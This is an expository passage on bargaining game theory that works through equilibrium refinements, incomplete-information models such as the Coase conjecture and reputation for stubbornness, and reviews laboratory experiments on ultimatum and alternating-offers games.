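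Dekel (1990), in *Simultaneous Offers and the Inefficiency of Bargaining*, gave the players a second attempt if their first claims were incompatible. The model might describe agents who cannot change their instructions during a meeting. The game has very many subgame-perfect equilibria. To narrow them down, Dekel used forward induction, the idea that players interpret an unexpected move as part of a sensible plan.

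Suppose the players expect to split the coins equally in round 1, but player 1 claims more and prevents an agreement. If δ is 0.9, this makes sense only if he plans to get more than 55.6 coins in round 2, because anything less would be worth under 50 today. Player 2 infers this and reduces her claim. Player 1 therefore gains by claiming more in round 1, so the equal split is no longer stable.

This reasoning rules out an agreement in round 1 unless each player gets more than all the coins would be worth to them a round later. If δ is 0.4, each must get more than 40 coins. If δ is one half or more, no such division exists, and only outcomes that waste some of the value remain. Patience therefore causes delay in this game, even though neither player has private information.

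Dekel found that this does not carry over to longer games. In a three-round example, stubbornness in round 1 could mean that a player plans to win in round 2 or in round 3, so the other player cannot tell how to respond, and an immediate agreement can survive. He also suggested that if his results seem unreasonable, using forward induction in other bargaining models may need better justification.

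### Bounds and the stationary equilibrium

An analyst who finds several equilibria can still calculate the least and the most that each player might get. In the strike example, the wage must be between 40 and 71.6 coins. Busch and Wen give a general method for very patient players. To find player 1's minimum, they calculate the most that player 2 can earn in a week of disagreement after compensating player 1 for not doing what would be best for him, then subtract this from 100 and halve the result. In the merger example, firm 2 can earn 40 coins, so firm 1 gets at least 30, and the same holds for firm 2. Any division that gives both firms more than 30 is possible if they are patient enough.

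Economists who need a single answer usually choose the stationary equilibrium. In Shaked's three-player game, this rules out the strategies under which a proposer who asks for one coin too many loses everything. Binmore and colleagues report that requiring the players' expectations to change continuously leads to the same division. Another argument for stationarity is that punishments require people to remember who did what. According to the class notes on Baron and Ferejohn's article, if δ partly reflects the chance of re-election, new members of a legislature may not know the history. Members who gain nothing by punishing an offender may also not bother.

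The main argument against it is the one made earlier, that stationary strategies require people to ignore what they have seen.

There may also be more than one stationary equilibrium. When members of a legislature divide a fixed budget by majority vote, their expected payoffs are the same in every stationary equilibrium. But Evdokimov (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, gives examples in which these payoffs can differ when the total depends on who joins the agreement. Any two of three players can make a deal, and chance picks the proposer. Players 2 and 3 can divide 100 coins between them, but any deal that includes player 1 is worth only 40. All three players have a δ of 0.9.

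If player 1 passes whenever it is his turn, players 2 and 3 each expect 42.9 coins, in today's terms, if there is no agreement now. This is more than the 40 coins he could share with one of them, so he is right to pass. If he instead makes a deal whenever he can, each deal leaves one of them out, and both expect only 35.3 coins. He can pay one of them that much out of the 40, so he is right to make the deal. In a third equilibrium, he passes two thirds of the time and they expect 40 coins each. All three equilibria are stationary, so restricting attention to stationary equilibria shows only that players 2 and 3 each expect between 35.3 and 42.9 coins.

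## Solving the game when one side's value or patience is unknown

When two players know each other's preferences, a refusal delays agreement, but neither learns anything from it. A seller who does not know how much a buyer would pay can learn from his refusal. A buyer who values the good at 10 coins loses more by turning down a price of 5 than one who values it at 6, so the buyers who refuse tend to have lower values. A seller whose offer fails should therefore lower her estimate of what this buyer would pay. The buyer can foresee this, so he may refuse a price below his value because he expects a lower one to follow.

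An equilibrium of such a game must specify beliefs as well as strategies. Economists usually use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which Tsoy (2018) defines for a buyer and a seller in *Alternating-offer bargaining with the global games information structure*. Each player's strategy must be optimal from every point in the game onwards, given that player's beliefs at that point. The beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

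Suppose 45 of every 100 buyers value a good at 10 coins and the other 55 value it at 4. If four fifths of the high-value buyers accept a price and nobody else does, 9 + 55 = 64 buyers refuse it. The seller should then believe that a buyer who refuses has the high value with probability 9/64, or about 14 per cent.

Bayes' rule does not apply after a move that no player makes in equilibrium. The other player may then believe almost anything, and the division can depend on that belief.

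### A seller with two offers

Suppose a seller faces one buyer from this population. The good is worth nothing to her if she keeps it. She can name a price in round 1 and, if the buyer refuses, another in round 2, after which the game ends. Both have a discount factor δ of 0.8. Solving the game starts from round 2, as in any game with a deadline, but now also requires tracking what the seller believes about the buyer.

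1. Let μ be the probability in round 2 that the buyer's value is 10. A price of 10 brings the seller 10μ on average, and a price of 4 brings her 4 for certain. Prices in between attract only the high-value buyer, who would also pay 10. She therefore asks 4 if μ is below 0.4 and 10 if it is above.
2. If the high-value buyer expects a price of 4 in round 2, waiting is worth 0.8 × (10 − 4) = 4.8 to him. He accepts any price up to 10 − 4.8 = 5.2 in round 1.
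3. The low-value buyer refuses any price above 4.
4. If the seller asks 5.2, only the low-value buyer refuses. By Bayes' rule μ falls to 0, so she asks 4 in round 2, as the high-value buyer expected.
5. The seller expects 0.45 × 5.2 + 0.55 × 0.8 × 4 = 2.34 + 1.76 = 4.1 coins.

Asking 4 at once would bring her 4. Any price between 4 and 5.2 sells to the same buyer as 5.2 does, for less.

Higher prices fail because the high-value buyer is unlikely to accept them. Suppose the seller asks 8. If the high-value buyer always accepted, a refusal would convince her that the buyer's value was 4, so she would ask 4 next and he would do better to refuse. If he always refused, she would still put the probability of a high value at 0.45 and ask 10 next, so he would do better to accept. In equilibrium he accepts with probability 5/27, about 19 per cent. After a refusal μ is then exactly 0.4, and the seller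 chooses at random between 4 and 10, with probabilities that make him indifferent between accepting and refusing 8. She expects only 3.6 coins from asking 8, and no price above 5.2 brings her more than 3.8.

A seller who could bind herself to a price of 10 in both rounds would expect 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, because the high-value buyer would gain nothing by waiting. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, credit Nancy Stokey with proving that the best binding policy is always to set one price and never lower it. Without a commitment, the seller would sell to the low-value buyer after a refusal, which costs her 0.4 coins. The formulas that Ausubel and colleagues give for an unlimited number of rounds produce the same two prices, 5.2 and then 4, so removing the deadline changes nothing here.

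### The Coase conjecture

For any δ, the seller in this example opens at 10 − 6δ and has an expected payoff of 4.5 − 0.5δ. With a δ of 0.99, she opens at 4.06 and her expected payoff is 4.005, barely more than she would get if every buyer had the low value. Shorter rounds raise δ, so a seller who can change her price more often earns less.

The effect is larger when most buyers have the high value. If 90 per cent of them would pay 10, a seller who can commit to a price of 10 expects 9 coins. If she cannot commit and δ is 0.99, she opens at 4.24, lowers the price in small steps to 4 over five rounds, and expects about 4.14. The high-value buyer accepts each price above 4 only some of the time. If he always accepted the first price, a refusal would show that the buyer had the low value, and the seller would cut the price straight to 4.

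The economist Ronald Coase described this problem in 1972 for a monopolist who sells a durable good and cannot stop her customers from waiting for her later prices. Faruk Gul, Hugo Sonnenschein and Robert Wilson proved a bargaining version in 1986. If the buyer's lowest possible value is above the seller's cost and offers are frequent enough, the first price is close to that lowest value and the sale takes place almost at once. In the two-value example, bargaining lasts at most a fixed number of rounds, whatever the value of δ (five when 90 per cent of buyers have the high value), so the delay shrinks towards zero as the rounds get shorter.

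The conclusion is weaker if the buyer's value may be as low as the seller's cost. Suppose his value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the good is worth nothing to the seller. If she could commit to a price of 50, she would earn 25 on average. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that with weekly offers and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, she opens at 4.2 in a stationary equilibrium and earns 2.1 on average. In other equilibria she earns close to 25 by lowering the price very slowly. If she cut it faster, the buyer would expect the low prices of the stationary equilibrium from then on.

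Letting the buyer make counter-offers does not encourage him to bid. A serious bid would reveal a high value, and the seller could then hold out for about half of it. If the buyer stays quiet, her next price will be low anyway. Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere proved that under stationary strategies and some further restrictions, the buyer never makes a serious offer when rounds are short enough. With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year and values spread evenly from zero, this holds for any round shorter than 21 months.

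Frequent offers do not prevent delay when the unknown fact, such as the quality of a used car, matters to both sides. Suppose half of the cars are bad, worth 0 to their owners and 4 to a buyer, and half are good, worth 8 to their owners and 10 to a buyer. The owner knows whether the car is good or bad, and the buyer makes every offer. A buyer who paid 8 immediately would get a car worth 7 on average.

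Ausubel and colleagues describe a result by Deneckere and Meng-Yu Liang for very frequent offers. Half of the bad cars sell immediately for 2 coins. All the other owners wait until coins have lost three quarters of their value, and then sell for 8. The owner of a bad car is indifferent between selling now and waiting, since 8 coins at that point are worth 2 now. The delay removes enough bad cars from the pool that those left are worth 8 on average, so the buyer doesn't lose money at that price.

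### When patience is the unknown

In 1985 Rubinstein extended his alternating-offers game to the case where player 1 does not know player 2's cost of delay. He found many equilibria, which differ in what player 1 would believe about that cost after an unexpected offer.

In one example, two players have three rounds to divide 100 coins, and player 2 proposes in rounds 1 and 3. Player 1's discount factor is 0.9. Player 2's is either 0.9, with probability 0.9, or 0.5, with probability 0.1, and only she knows which.

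In round 3 she would take everything, so in round 2 she would refuse any offer below 90 coins if she is patient, or below 50 if she is impatient. If Player 1 held his original belief, he would offer 90 and keep 10, because an offer of 50 would be accepted with probability only 0.1 and bring him 0.1 × 50 = 5 on average. If he were sure that she was impatient, he would offer 50 and keep 50. After discounting for the one-round delay, refusing in round 1 is worth 9 coins to him if he holds his original belief and 45 if he is sure that she is impatient.

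In one equilibrium, both types of player 2 offer player 1 9 coins in round 1 and he accepts. In another, both offer 19, and he would treat any other offer as proof of impatience and refuse it unless it gave him at least 45. If a patient player 2 offered 9, he would refuse and offer her 50 in round 2. She would refuse that and take all 100 coins in round 3, which are worth 81 in round 1, the same amount she keeps by offering 19. An impatient player 2 could keep at most 55 by making a different offer. Any offer from 9 to 19 can be part of an equilibrium in the same way, and Bayes' rule excludes none of these equilibria.

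The belief that supports an offer of 19 is hard to defend. Both types would rather pay 9, so a low offer is no sign of impatience. Rubinstein added conditions on beliefs that rule out threats of this kind. Under these conditions, if player 1 thinks player 2 is likely enough to be impatient, he opens with an offer that only an impatient player 2 accepts. A patient player 2 refuses and makes a counter-offer, which player 1 accepts. If player 1 thinks impatience is less likely, he opens with an offer that both types accept. Ausubel and colleagues object that such criteria are necessarily ad hoc, and that different ones have led to different predictions.

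Even when each side knows the other's value very precisely, the outcome may differ from the one under full information. In Tsoy's model, a buyer's and a seller's values are so closely related that each knows the other's almost exactly, yet if offers are frequent, the equilibria still include unequal divisions and long delays. A buyer who is almost certain of the seller's cost must allow for a seller who is slightly wrong about his value, who must allow for a buyer who is slightly wrong about her cost, and this chain of possibilities eventually covers every value. If the seller makes a surprising offer, the buyer may assume that her cost is the lowest he had thought possible and hold out for a low price. A low-value buyer's reluctance to pay can then make buyers with higher values reluctant too, step by step up the chain, so the seller does badly whatever her cost.

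Uncertainty about patience alone need not cause waste, since the two sides could settle at once on a price between their known values. But uncertainty about values can make some waste unavoidable. Ausubel and colleagues describe a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own value and cannot be sure that a sale is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can complete every worthwhile sale without a subsidy.

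If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best procedure captures 84 per cent of the possible gains from trade. It completes a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25, so a seller who values the good at 30 and a buyer who values it at 50 do not trade.

### Players who may be stubborn

In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Abreu and Gul introduced uncertainty about whether each player is stubborn, meaning that they demand a fixed share and never accept less. Heggedal and colleagues explain why ordinary players copy stubborn ones. If only stubborn players demanded 60 coins, anyone who demanded 60 would convince the other side that resistance was useless and get 60 at once. Ordinary players would therefore demand 60 too.

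Suppose two players each demand 60 of 100 coins, and each can either hold out or give in and take 40. Both discount at 1 per cent a day, so a player who waits another day before taking the 40 coins loses about 0.4. If the other player gives in that day, the one who waited gains 20. Each is therefore willing to wait only if the other gives in with a probability of at least 0.4/20, or 2 per cent, a day. In equilibrium, ordinary players give in at random at that rate.

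By Bayes' rule, each day without a concession makes it more likely that a player is stubborn. If each player is stubborn with probability 5 per cent at the start, this probability grows by 2 per cent a day and reaches certainty after about 150 days, by which time every ordinary player has given in. Waiting is never better than giving in on the first day, so each ordinary player expects 40 coins, compared with 50 from an equal split on that day. More frequent offers do not shorten the delay, because its length depends on the discount rates, the demands and the initial chance of stubbornness.

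A player gains from a stronger reputation for stubbornness. If player 2 is stubborn with probability 2.5 per cent and player 1 with 5 per cent, player 2 gives in at the start half of the time, which raises player 1's expected payoff from 40 coins to 50. A player also gains from being more patient than the opponent. Suppose both are stubborn with probability 5 per cent, but player 2 discounts at 2 per cent a day. Player 1 must then give in at 4 per cent a day to keep her waiting, so his reputation for stubbornness grows twice as fast as hers. Both reputations must reach certainty on the same day, so she must give in at the start with probability 78 per cent. If each player's chance of stubbornness is 1 in 10,000, that probability rises to 99 per cent.

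Abreu and Gul proved that the order of offers does not matter in this setting if both players can make offers frequently. Under full information, a player who makes two offers for every one from the other side gets about two thirds of the pie when rounds are short. Here the extra offers don't help, because a player who changes a demand reveals that he is not stubborn, while the other player still might be. The player who changed his demand then has to give way almost at once, for the same reason as Coase's seller.

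As stubborn players become rarer, the delay before agreement shrinks to zero. If stubborn players might hold many different demands, each player's share approaches the other player's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. For example, if player 1's rate is 1 per cent a day and player 2's is 2 per cent, player 1's share approaches two thirds, as in the alternating-offers game with short rounds.

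Tsoy criticizes the models for not explaining where the stubborn players come from. Heggedal and colleagues cite a partial answer from Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi, who showed that natural selection need not eliminate stubborn players if the effort of calculating a good strategy lowers a player's payoff even slightly.

A reputation for stubbornness may also become a burden to a player in more than one dispute. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) models a central player, such as a firm, that bargains with two others at once, such as two unions. Everyone sees every concession, and the firm is either stubborn towards both unions or towards neither, so if it gives in to one, it has to give in to the other.

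Suppose the demands are the same, each dispute is over 100 coins and the discount rate is 1 per cent a day. The larger union is stubborn with probability 20 per cent, the firm with 10 and the smaller union with 8. If the disputes were separate, the firm would expect 84 coins in total and the smaller union 40. When they are linked, the larger union waits at first. The firm now delays both settlements by holding out against the smaller union, so it holds out only if the smaller union gives in at a rate of 4 per cent a day instead of 2. The smaller union's reputation for stubbornness therefore grows faster. For its own reputation to keep up, the firm has to give in to both unions at the start with probability 21 per cent. It then expects 80 coins, and the smaller union 44.

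Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser prove that a linked reputation never benefits the central player. It changes the payoffs only if one of the two opponents starts with the strongest reputation of the three players, in which case that opponent loses too.

### Laboratory tests

Most experiments on the Coase conjecture have contradicted it. In one by Amnon Rapoport, Ido Erev and Rami Zwick (1995), a seller faced a single buyer whose value could lie anywhere in a range. Opening prices were higher when the players were more patient, and they exceeded the most profitable price the seller could have committed to.

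Fanning and Kloosterman (2022), in *An experimental test of the Coase conjecture*, suspected that tests of the conjecture contained a second unknown, how much each person cares about fairness. They made this the only unknown. One player proposed divisions of 100 chips until the other accepted. If both players are purely selfish, the proposer should take everything. But if some responders will refuse anything less than an equal share of the money, a refusal makes it more likely that the proposer faces one of them, so she should raise her offer. Selfish responders should foresee this and also refuse low offers. If the players are patient, they should agree on an equal split almost immediately.

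The figures here come from the 2017 working paper *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture*. The 236 participants, students at the University of Virginia, kept one role and met a new partner in each of up to ten games. In every round the proposer made an offer while the responder stated the smallest offer he would accept. Chips lost 5 per cent of their value after each refusal. Other groups played an ultimatum game with the same chips. In half the sessions a chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal split of the money required her to give up 75 chips. The table shows averages from the last five games of those sessions.

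| | No deadline | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| First offer (chips) | 69.7 | 55.3 |
| Smallest offer acceptable in round 1 (chips) | 71.6 | 36.1 |
| Proposer's earnings | 72.0 | 99.8 |
| Responder's earnings | 70.7 | 46.6 |
| Value left after delay and refusals | 95% | 80% |

Accepted offers in the game without a deadline averaged 74.7 chips, almost exactly the equal split. Proposers whose round 1 offers were refused raised them from 64.1 to 69.4 chips on average. When chips were worth the same to both players, first offers hardly differed between the two games, but responders again held out for more when there was no deadline (46.2 chips, against 27.8). Similar responders thus asked for much more when a refusal could lead to a better offer, as Coase's argument requires.

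A weaker point is that 57 per cent of those responders insisted on at least 50 chips, though a selfish responder should have accepted anything above 47.5. Fanning and Kloosterman suggest that people followed rules of thumb instead of weighing the cost of another round precisely. Proposers also had to learn. When their chips were worth more, their average first offer rose from 46.6 in the first game to 70.9 in the last.

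Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model by placing stubborn opponents in the experiment. Two participants announced demands, and if these were incompatible, each repeatedly chose between insisting and giving in. As predicted, some participants copied the stubborn opponents' demands. Others gave way to these opponents from the start by making modest demands. But participants made aggressive demands more often and stayed in conflict longer than the theory predicts.

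The experimenters had introduced the opponents being copied. Heggedal and colleagues also ran groups without computer players, where any stubbornness had to come from the participants themselves. In those groups, giving people an outside option did not reduce the number of aggressive demands, although it sharply reduced them in groups where everyone knew how common the computer players were. Some participants kept making aggressive demands in the later games. In a real negotiation nobody announces how many stubborn people there are, so the two sides may start with different estimates, which the model rules out.

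## Comparing the predicted division with observed bargaining

Since the early 1980s, experimenters have tested these games by paying people to play them. The players are usually students, who bargain anonymously over a few dollars and meet a new partner in each game. Experimenters set the number of rounds, the order of proposals and the rate at which the money loses value, so they can work out in advance what two selfish, rational players would do.

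Experimental results can fit the theory if people reach the predicted division, or if the division at least moves in the predicted direction when the experimenter changes the players' patience or the number of rounds. For example, if every proposer gave away ten coins more than necessary, the theory would still correctly predict the differences between games, even though every predicted division would be wrong.

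### One round

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published an experiment on the ultimatum game in 1982. Twenty-one proposers each had between 4 and 10 German marks to divide with a responder. In theory they should have offered next to nothing. According to Falk's lecture slides *Bargaining experiments*, they offered 37 per cent on average, and seven offered half. When the participants played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent and only two proposers offered half, but responders refused five of the 21 offers.

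Hundreds of later sessions have produced similar numbers. Tisserand, in *Ultimatum game*, combined 97 results from 42 articles published between 1983 and 2012 and found an average offer of 42.3 per cent. An earlier analysis of 75 results from 37 papers found an average offer of 40 per cent, with 16 per cent of offers refused. Very few proposers offer anything close to the predicted amount. In 875 games that Falk tabulates, 71 per cent of offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the money, and fewer than 4 per cent were below 20 per cent.

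People might be readier to turn down two dollars out of ten than twenty out of a hundred. Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith raised the amount from $10 to $100 and found that offers did not depend on it. Some responders refused as much as $30. Lisa Cameron ran the game in Indonesia with amounts of up to $100, when annual output per person there was about $670. Offers moved closer to half as the amount rose, and responders refused as readily as before. *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers*, which pools 31 studies, reports a practically zero effect on ultimatum offers, 0.02 standard deviations. The analysis of 37 papers did find somewhat lower offers and fewer refusals with larger amounts, so the question is not fully settled, but nobody has found stakes that bring offers near the prediction.

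Responders also don't learn to accept low offers with practice, which suggests that refusing money isn't just a beginner's mistake. Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, pooled data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly and found that experienced responders were more likely to accept high offers and more likely to refuse low ones. Responders were also less likely to accept a given offer if the previous one had been generous.

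Offers differ from place to place. In 1991 Alvin Roth and colleagues ran the same game in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Tokyo and Jerusalem. By the tenth game, the most common offer was half in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, 40 or 45 per cent in Tokyo, and 40 per cent in Jerusalem. Responders in Jerusalem were the most willing to accept a given offer. Joseph Henrich and colleagues found a much wider range in small societies. The Machiguenga of Peru offered 26 per cent on average and refused only one offer in 21, while the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered 58 per cent. Among the Tsimané of Bolivia, proposers offered 37 per cent even though responders refused none of the 70 offers.

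The predicted division therefore fails altogether in the one-round game. Responders turn down money, and at least some proposers give away more than they need to.

### Two rounds, and a result that seemed to save the theory

Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton replied to Güth and his colleagues in 1985 with a two-round game. The players had 100 pence to divide in round 1 and 25 in round 2. A responder who refuses the first offer can get at most about 25 pence, so the predicted first offer is about 25.

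In the first game, the most common offer was 50 pence, and responders refused 15 per cent of the offers. The responders then became the proposers in a second game, unaware that they had no opponents. Their most common offer was 25 pence, as the theory predicts. Having been responders themselves, they seemed to understand how little a refusal was worth.

Falk lists three reasons for doubt. The instructions told participants that they would do the experimenters a favour by maximising their winnings. A 75 to 25 split is also much less lopsided than the 99 to 1 of the ultimatum game, so people may have accepted it because it was bearable rather than because it was the equilibrium. And since participants swapped roles, someone who kept 75 pence could feel that everyone had had a turn.

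Güth and Reinhard Tietz tested the second doubt in 1988 with two-round games whose predicted divisions were far more unequal. They used amounts of 5, 15 and 35 marks, and players swapped roles after the first game. The table gives the average first offers in per cent.

| δ | Predicted offer | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 24 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 30 | 41 |

The higher discount factor was predicted to raise the offer by 80 points, but it raised it by only 6 in the first game and 8 in the second. When δ was 0.1, offers moved further from the prediction and closer to an equal split as players gained experience. When δ was 0.9, a move towards an equal split was also a move towards the prediction, so we can't use those games to distinguish the two.

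*An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining* (Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel, 1986) reproduced the 1985 offers in a two-round game, then added rounds. First proposers consistently offered the responder the whole amount that would be left in round 2, which is the predicted offer in a two-round game but not in a longer one.

If there are 100 coins in round 1, 50 in round 2 and 25 in round 3, backward induction gives a first offer of 25, but someone who looks only at the next round's total would offer 50. Neelin and colleagues concluded that it had been premature to call the players gamesmen. Most of their first proposers made the same offer in any given game. They thought this was perhaps their strongest result, because it suggested that some other model might fit.

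### Changing one thing at a time

With a single set of discount factors, a prediction may fit the data by luck. Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, therefore varied the number of rounds and each player's discount factor separately. Pairs of players divided $30. Each participant kept one role for ten games, met a different opponent in each, and received the winnings from one randomly chosen game. Falk describes the two-round games, in which the predicted offer, as a share of the money, equals the responder's discount factor.

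| Proposer's δ | Responder's δ | Predicted offer | Observed first offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40% | Approached 40% over the ten games |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% | Not distinguishable from half |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | Below half in all but the last game |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 60% | Lower still, though the difference may be chance |

The first row alone appears to support the prediction, but the changes between rows contradict it. The second row differs from the first only in the proposer's patience, which should not affect offers in a two-round game, yet offers rose. The responder is more patient in the third row than in the second, which should raise the offer by 20 points, but offers fell. Ochs and Roth concluded that the equilibrium had little predictive power if the players wanted only money. In all their games, the first proposer had an advantage, even when the theory favoured the other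 player.

Ochs and Roth also found that responders who refused an offer usually made a counter-offer that was worth less to them than the offer they had refused. Suppose a responder with a discount factor of 0.4 refuses 35 of 100 coins and then asks for 60 in round 2. Those 60 coins are worth 24 in round 1, so she loses 11 coins even if she gets everything she asks for. Experimenters call this a disadvantageous counter-offer. Ochs and Roth found the same pattern when they reexamined data from earlier experiments. The percentages below are from Falk. For the ultimatum game, which has no counter-offer, they count refusals of any positive amount.

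| Experiment | Games | First offers refused | Refusals that were disadvantageous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze | 42 | 19% | 88% |
| Binmore, Shaked and Sutton | 81 | 15% | 75% |
| Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel | 165 | 14% | 65% |
| Ochs and Roth | 760 | 16% | 81% |

A refusal alone might mean that the responder hopes for more in the next round. These counter-offers are harder to explain that way, because a responder who refuses 35 and then asks for the equivalent of 24 is not trying to get the most money.

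### The same games thirty years later

Experimenters in Oslo and Copenhagen repeated three of these games between 2019 and 2021, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They also asked whether the result depended on how an experimenter makes delay costly, and they did it in three ways:

- **Shrinking amounts.** After a refusal the money is worth less to each player, as in the original. Everything happens within one session.
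- **Late payment.** The bargaining still takes place in one session, but each refusal postpones a player's payment by a week or a month.
- **Late bargaining.** Each round takes place a week after the one before, online.

The first two methods involved 300 students and 1,500 games, with 250 games for each row of the table below. The online games involved another 100 people and 250 games. When delay meant a real wait, the experimenters estimated discount factors by asking participants to choose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, then used the average factors to calculate the predictions. Figures are percentages of the amount in round 1.

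| How delay costs | Rounds | Proposer / responder | Predicted offer | Average offer | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking amounts | 3 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 16 | 43.4 | 13 |
| Shrinking amounts | 2 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 40 | 42.3 | 12 |
| Shrinking amounts | 2 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 60 | 45.4 | 23 |
| Late payment | 3 | week / month | 10.9 | 44.5 | 36 |
| Late payment | 2 | week / month | 83.6 | 46.4 | 28 |
| Late payment | 2 | week / week | 87.0 | 49.5 | 36 |
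| Late bargaining | 3 | week / week | 9.5 | 44.4 | 29–36 |
| Late bargaining | 2 | week / week | 89.3 | 45.6 | 29–36 |

The predicted offers run from 9.5 to 89.3, and the average offers from 42.3 to 49.5.

A third round gives the last proposal back to the first proposer, so the theory predicts a much lower first offer. When delay shrank the amount to be divided, the first offer should have fallen from 40 to 16, but it rose by about one point. When delay meant real waiting, the offer should have fallen by more than 70 points, but it fell by only one or two. No statistical test found a difference with either kind of delay, and the prediction that the last proposal is valuable fails completely here.

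The predicted effect of the responder's patience matches the observed offers somewhat better. Raising her discount factor from 0.4 to 0.6 should add 20 points to the offer but added 3. Shortening her wait for payment from a month to a week should add a little over 3 points and added 3. In each comparison, two of the four tests detected a difference. The offers are still far from the predicted 84 or 87, so the prediction holds in direction at best.

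The one close fit, 42.3 per cent observed against 40 predicted, is no stronger evidence for the theory than the first row of the previous table. People offered a bit over 40 per cent in all of these games, and the theory's prediction for this game happens to be 40.

Under full information, responders should have accepted all of these first offers. They refused between an eighth and a third of them, and refused significantly more often when payment was delayed than when the amount shrank. That could be because a player knows how long the other will have to wait but not how much the other minds waiting. A weakness of the online games is that about half of the players dropped out at some stage, and a program based on how people had played in the laboratory answered for them.

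### Why offering less would not have paid

Proposers who offer 45 per cent may be generous, or they may expect lower offers to be refused. Berninghaus, Güth and Schosser (2012), in *Backward Induction or Forward Reasoning*, provide enough data to see what lower offers would have brought. In their experiment, 248 people new to bargaining experiments played four games, with up to two, three, four and five rounds. The amount to be divided shrank irregularly after each refusal, and the game could end by chance. The predicted offers were 36, 24, 24 and 25.5 out of 100, respectively, while the average offers were 44.2, 45.0, 43.3 and 44.8.

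Adding up the four games gives these acceptance rates:

| First offer (of 100) | Number of offers | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | 23 | 9% |
| 30 to under 35 | 32 | 44% |
| 35 to under 40 | 37 | 51% |
| 40 to under 45 | 142 | 73% |
| 45 to under 50 | 80 | 93% |
| 50 or more | 182 | 100% |

A proposer who offers 45 has a 93 per cent chance of keeping 55, which is worth 51 coins on average. By the same calculation, an offer of 40 is worth 44 coins and an offer of 35 is worth 33. The predicted offer of 24 is worth less than 7, because only two of the 23 offers below 30 were accepted. These figures leave out whatever the proposer might still get in a later round, which isn't much when the amount shrinks and the game may stop. Berninghaus and colleagues conclude that first offers below 45 are unprofitable.

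A proposer who cares only about money and knows how these responders behave should offer about 45. About 30 per cent of the proposers offered exactly half, and another 30 per cent offered between 40 and 45, slightly less than the best offer. The responders, however, depart from the theory by rejecting some positive offers. Backward induction starts by assuming that whoever answers last will accept anything, and this error carries through to every earlier calculation.

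### Games with no deadline

People can't bargain forever in a laboratory, but experimenters can leave the last round unspecified. Eythan Weg, Amnon Rapoport and Dan Felsenthal did this in a 1990 study of bargaining over 60 Israeli shekels, which Zwick and Mak describe in *Gaming with Fairness*, a review of alternating-offers experiments. In one experiment, the first proposer's discount factor was 0.9, 0.67 or 0.5, and the other player's was 0.5, 0.67 or 0.9, respectively. The predicted shares for the first proposer were 91, 60 and 18 per cent. In a second experiment with much faster losses, they were 91, 86 and 55 per cent.

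The average agreements came in exactly the opposite order from the one predicted. First proposers did worst when they were the patient side and best when they were the impatient side. The results did not move closer to the theory with practice, and many of the counter-offers were disadvantageous. In 1992 Rami Zwick, Rapoport and John Howard got similar results when refusing an offer risked a breakdown in bargaining instead of reducing the value of the resource.

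Weg and his colleagues found that a model of equal money payoffs fitted well, which would explain the reversal when agreement came late. Suppose a player refuses the first offer, and coins then keep half their value for player 1 and nine tenths for player 2. For both to leave with equal money, player 1 needs about 64 of the 100 coins and player 2 about 36, so the less patient player gets more coins.

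This result is strong evidence against the theory, which predicts that patience decides the division when there is no deadline. The close fit in Heggedal and colleagues' test of outside options does little to offset it, because the theory predicts that two equally patient players will split the money almost equally, and fair-minded players would do the same.

Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson (2007), in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, also gave the players unequal discount factors. Their results were more mixed, with learning, rationality and fairness all affecting the outcome. A simple model of people who improve their next move a little, without looking far ahead, predicted rather well whether opening proposals would be higher or lower than what players had agreed on in the previous period. To predict the size of the changes correctly, they had to add a tendency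 to refuse unequal offers.

### A flat fee, where the extreme prediction works

Rapoport, Weg and Felsenthal also ran a game in which players divided 30 shekels and paid a flat fee for each round of delay. In the unequal games, one player's fee was 0.1 shekels and the other's was 2.5. In theory, the player with the lower fee gets everything, apart from a tiny share when the other goes first. This division is as unequal as the one predicted for the ultimatum game, so the prediction should fail just as badly.

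Zwick and Mak call the support for the theory strong and stress that it does not rest on averages. With experience, players with the lower fee generally obtained about what the equilibrium predicts. Later experiments replicated the result, including one in which players divided a loss instead of a gain.

In 1994, Weg and Zwick made a small change by letting either player quit in half of the sessions. Pairs divided $20, with one player paying $2 a round and the other 10 cents. A player who quit received nothing and still owed the fees so far, so in theory the option should have had no effect. The figures are for the third time that participants took the role.

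| | Without quitting | With quitting |
|---|---|---|
| Low-fee player got at least 80%, having gone first | 59% of games | 0% |
| Low-fee player got at least 80%, having gone second | 28% of games | 11% |
| First demand that a quarter of the low-fee first proposers reached | $18 | $14 |

Players quit in only 4 of 108 games, but the option to quit still led the stronger side to ask for less, and this effect persisted. The success of the flat-fee prediction is therefore not very reassuring, because the prediction gets the size right under one set of rules but fails under another that the theory treats as equivalent.

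### Patience that people really have

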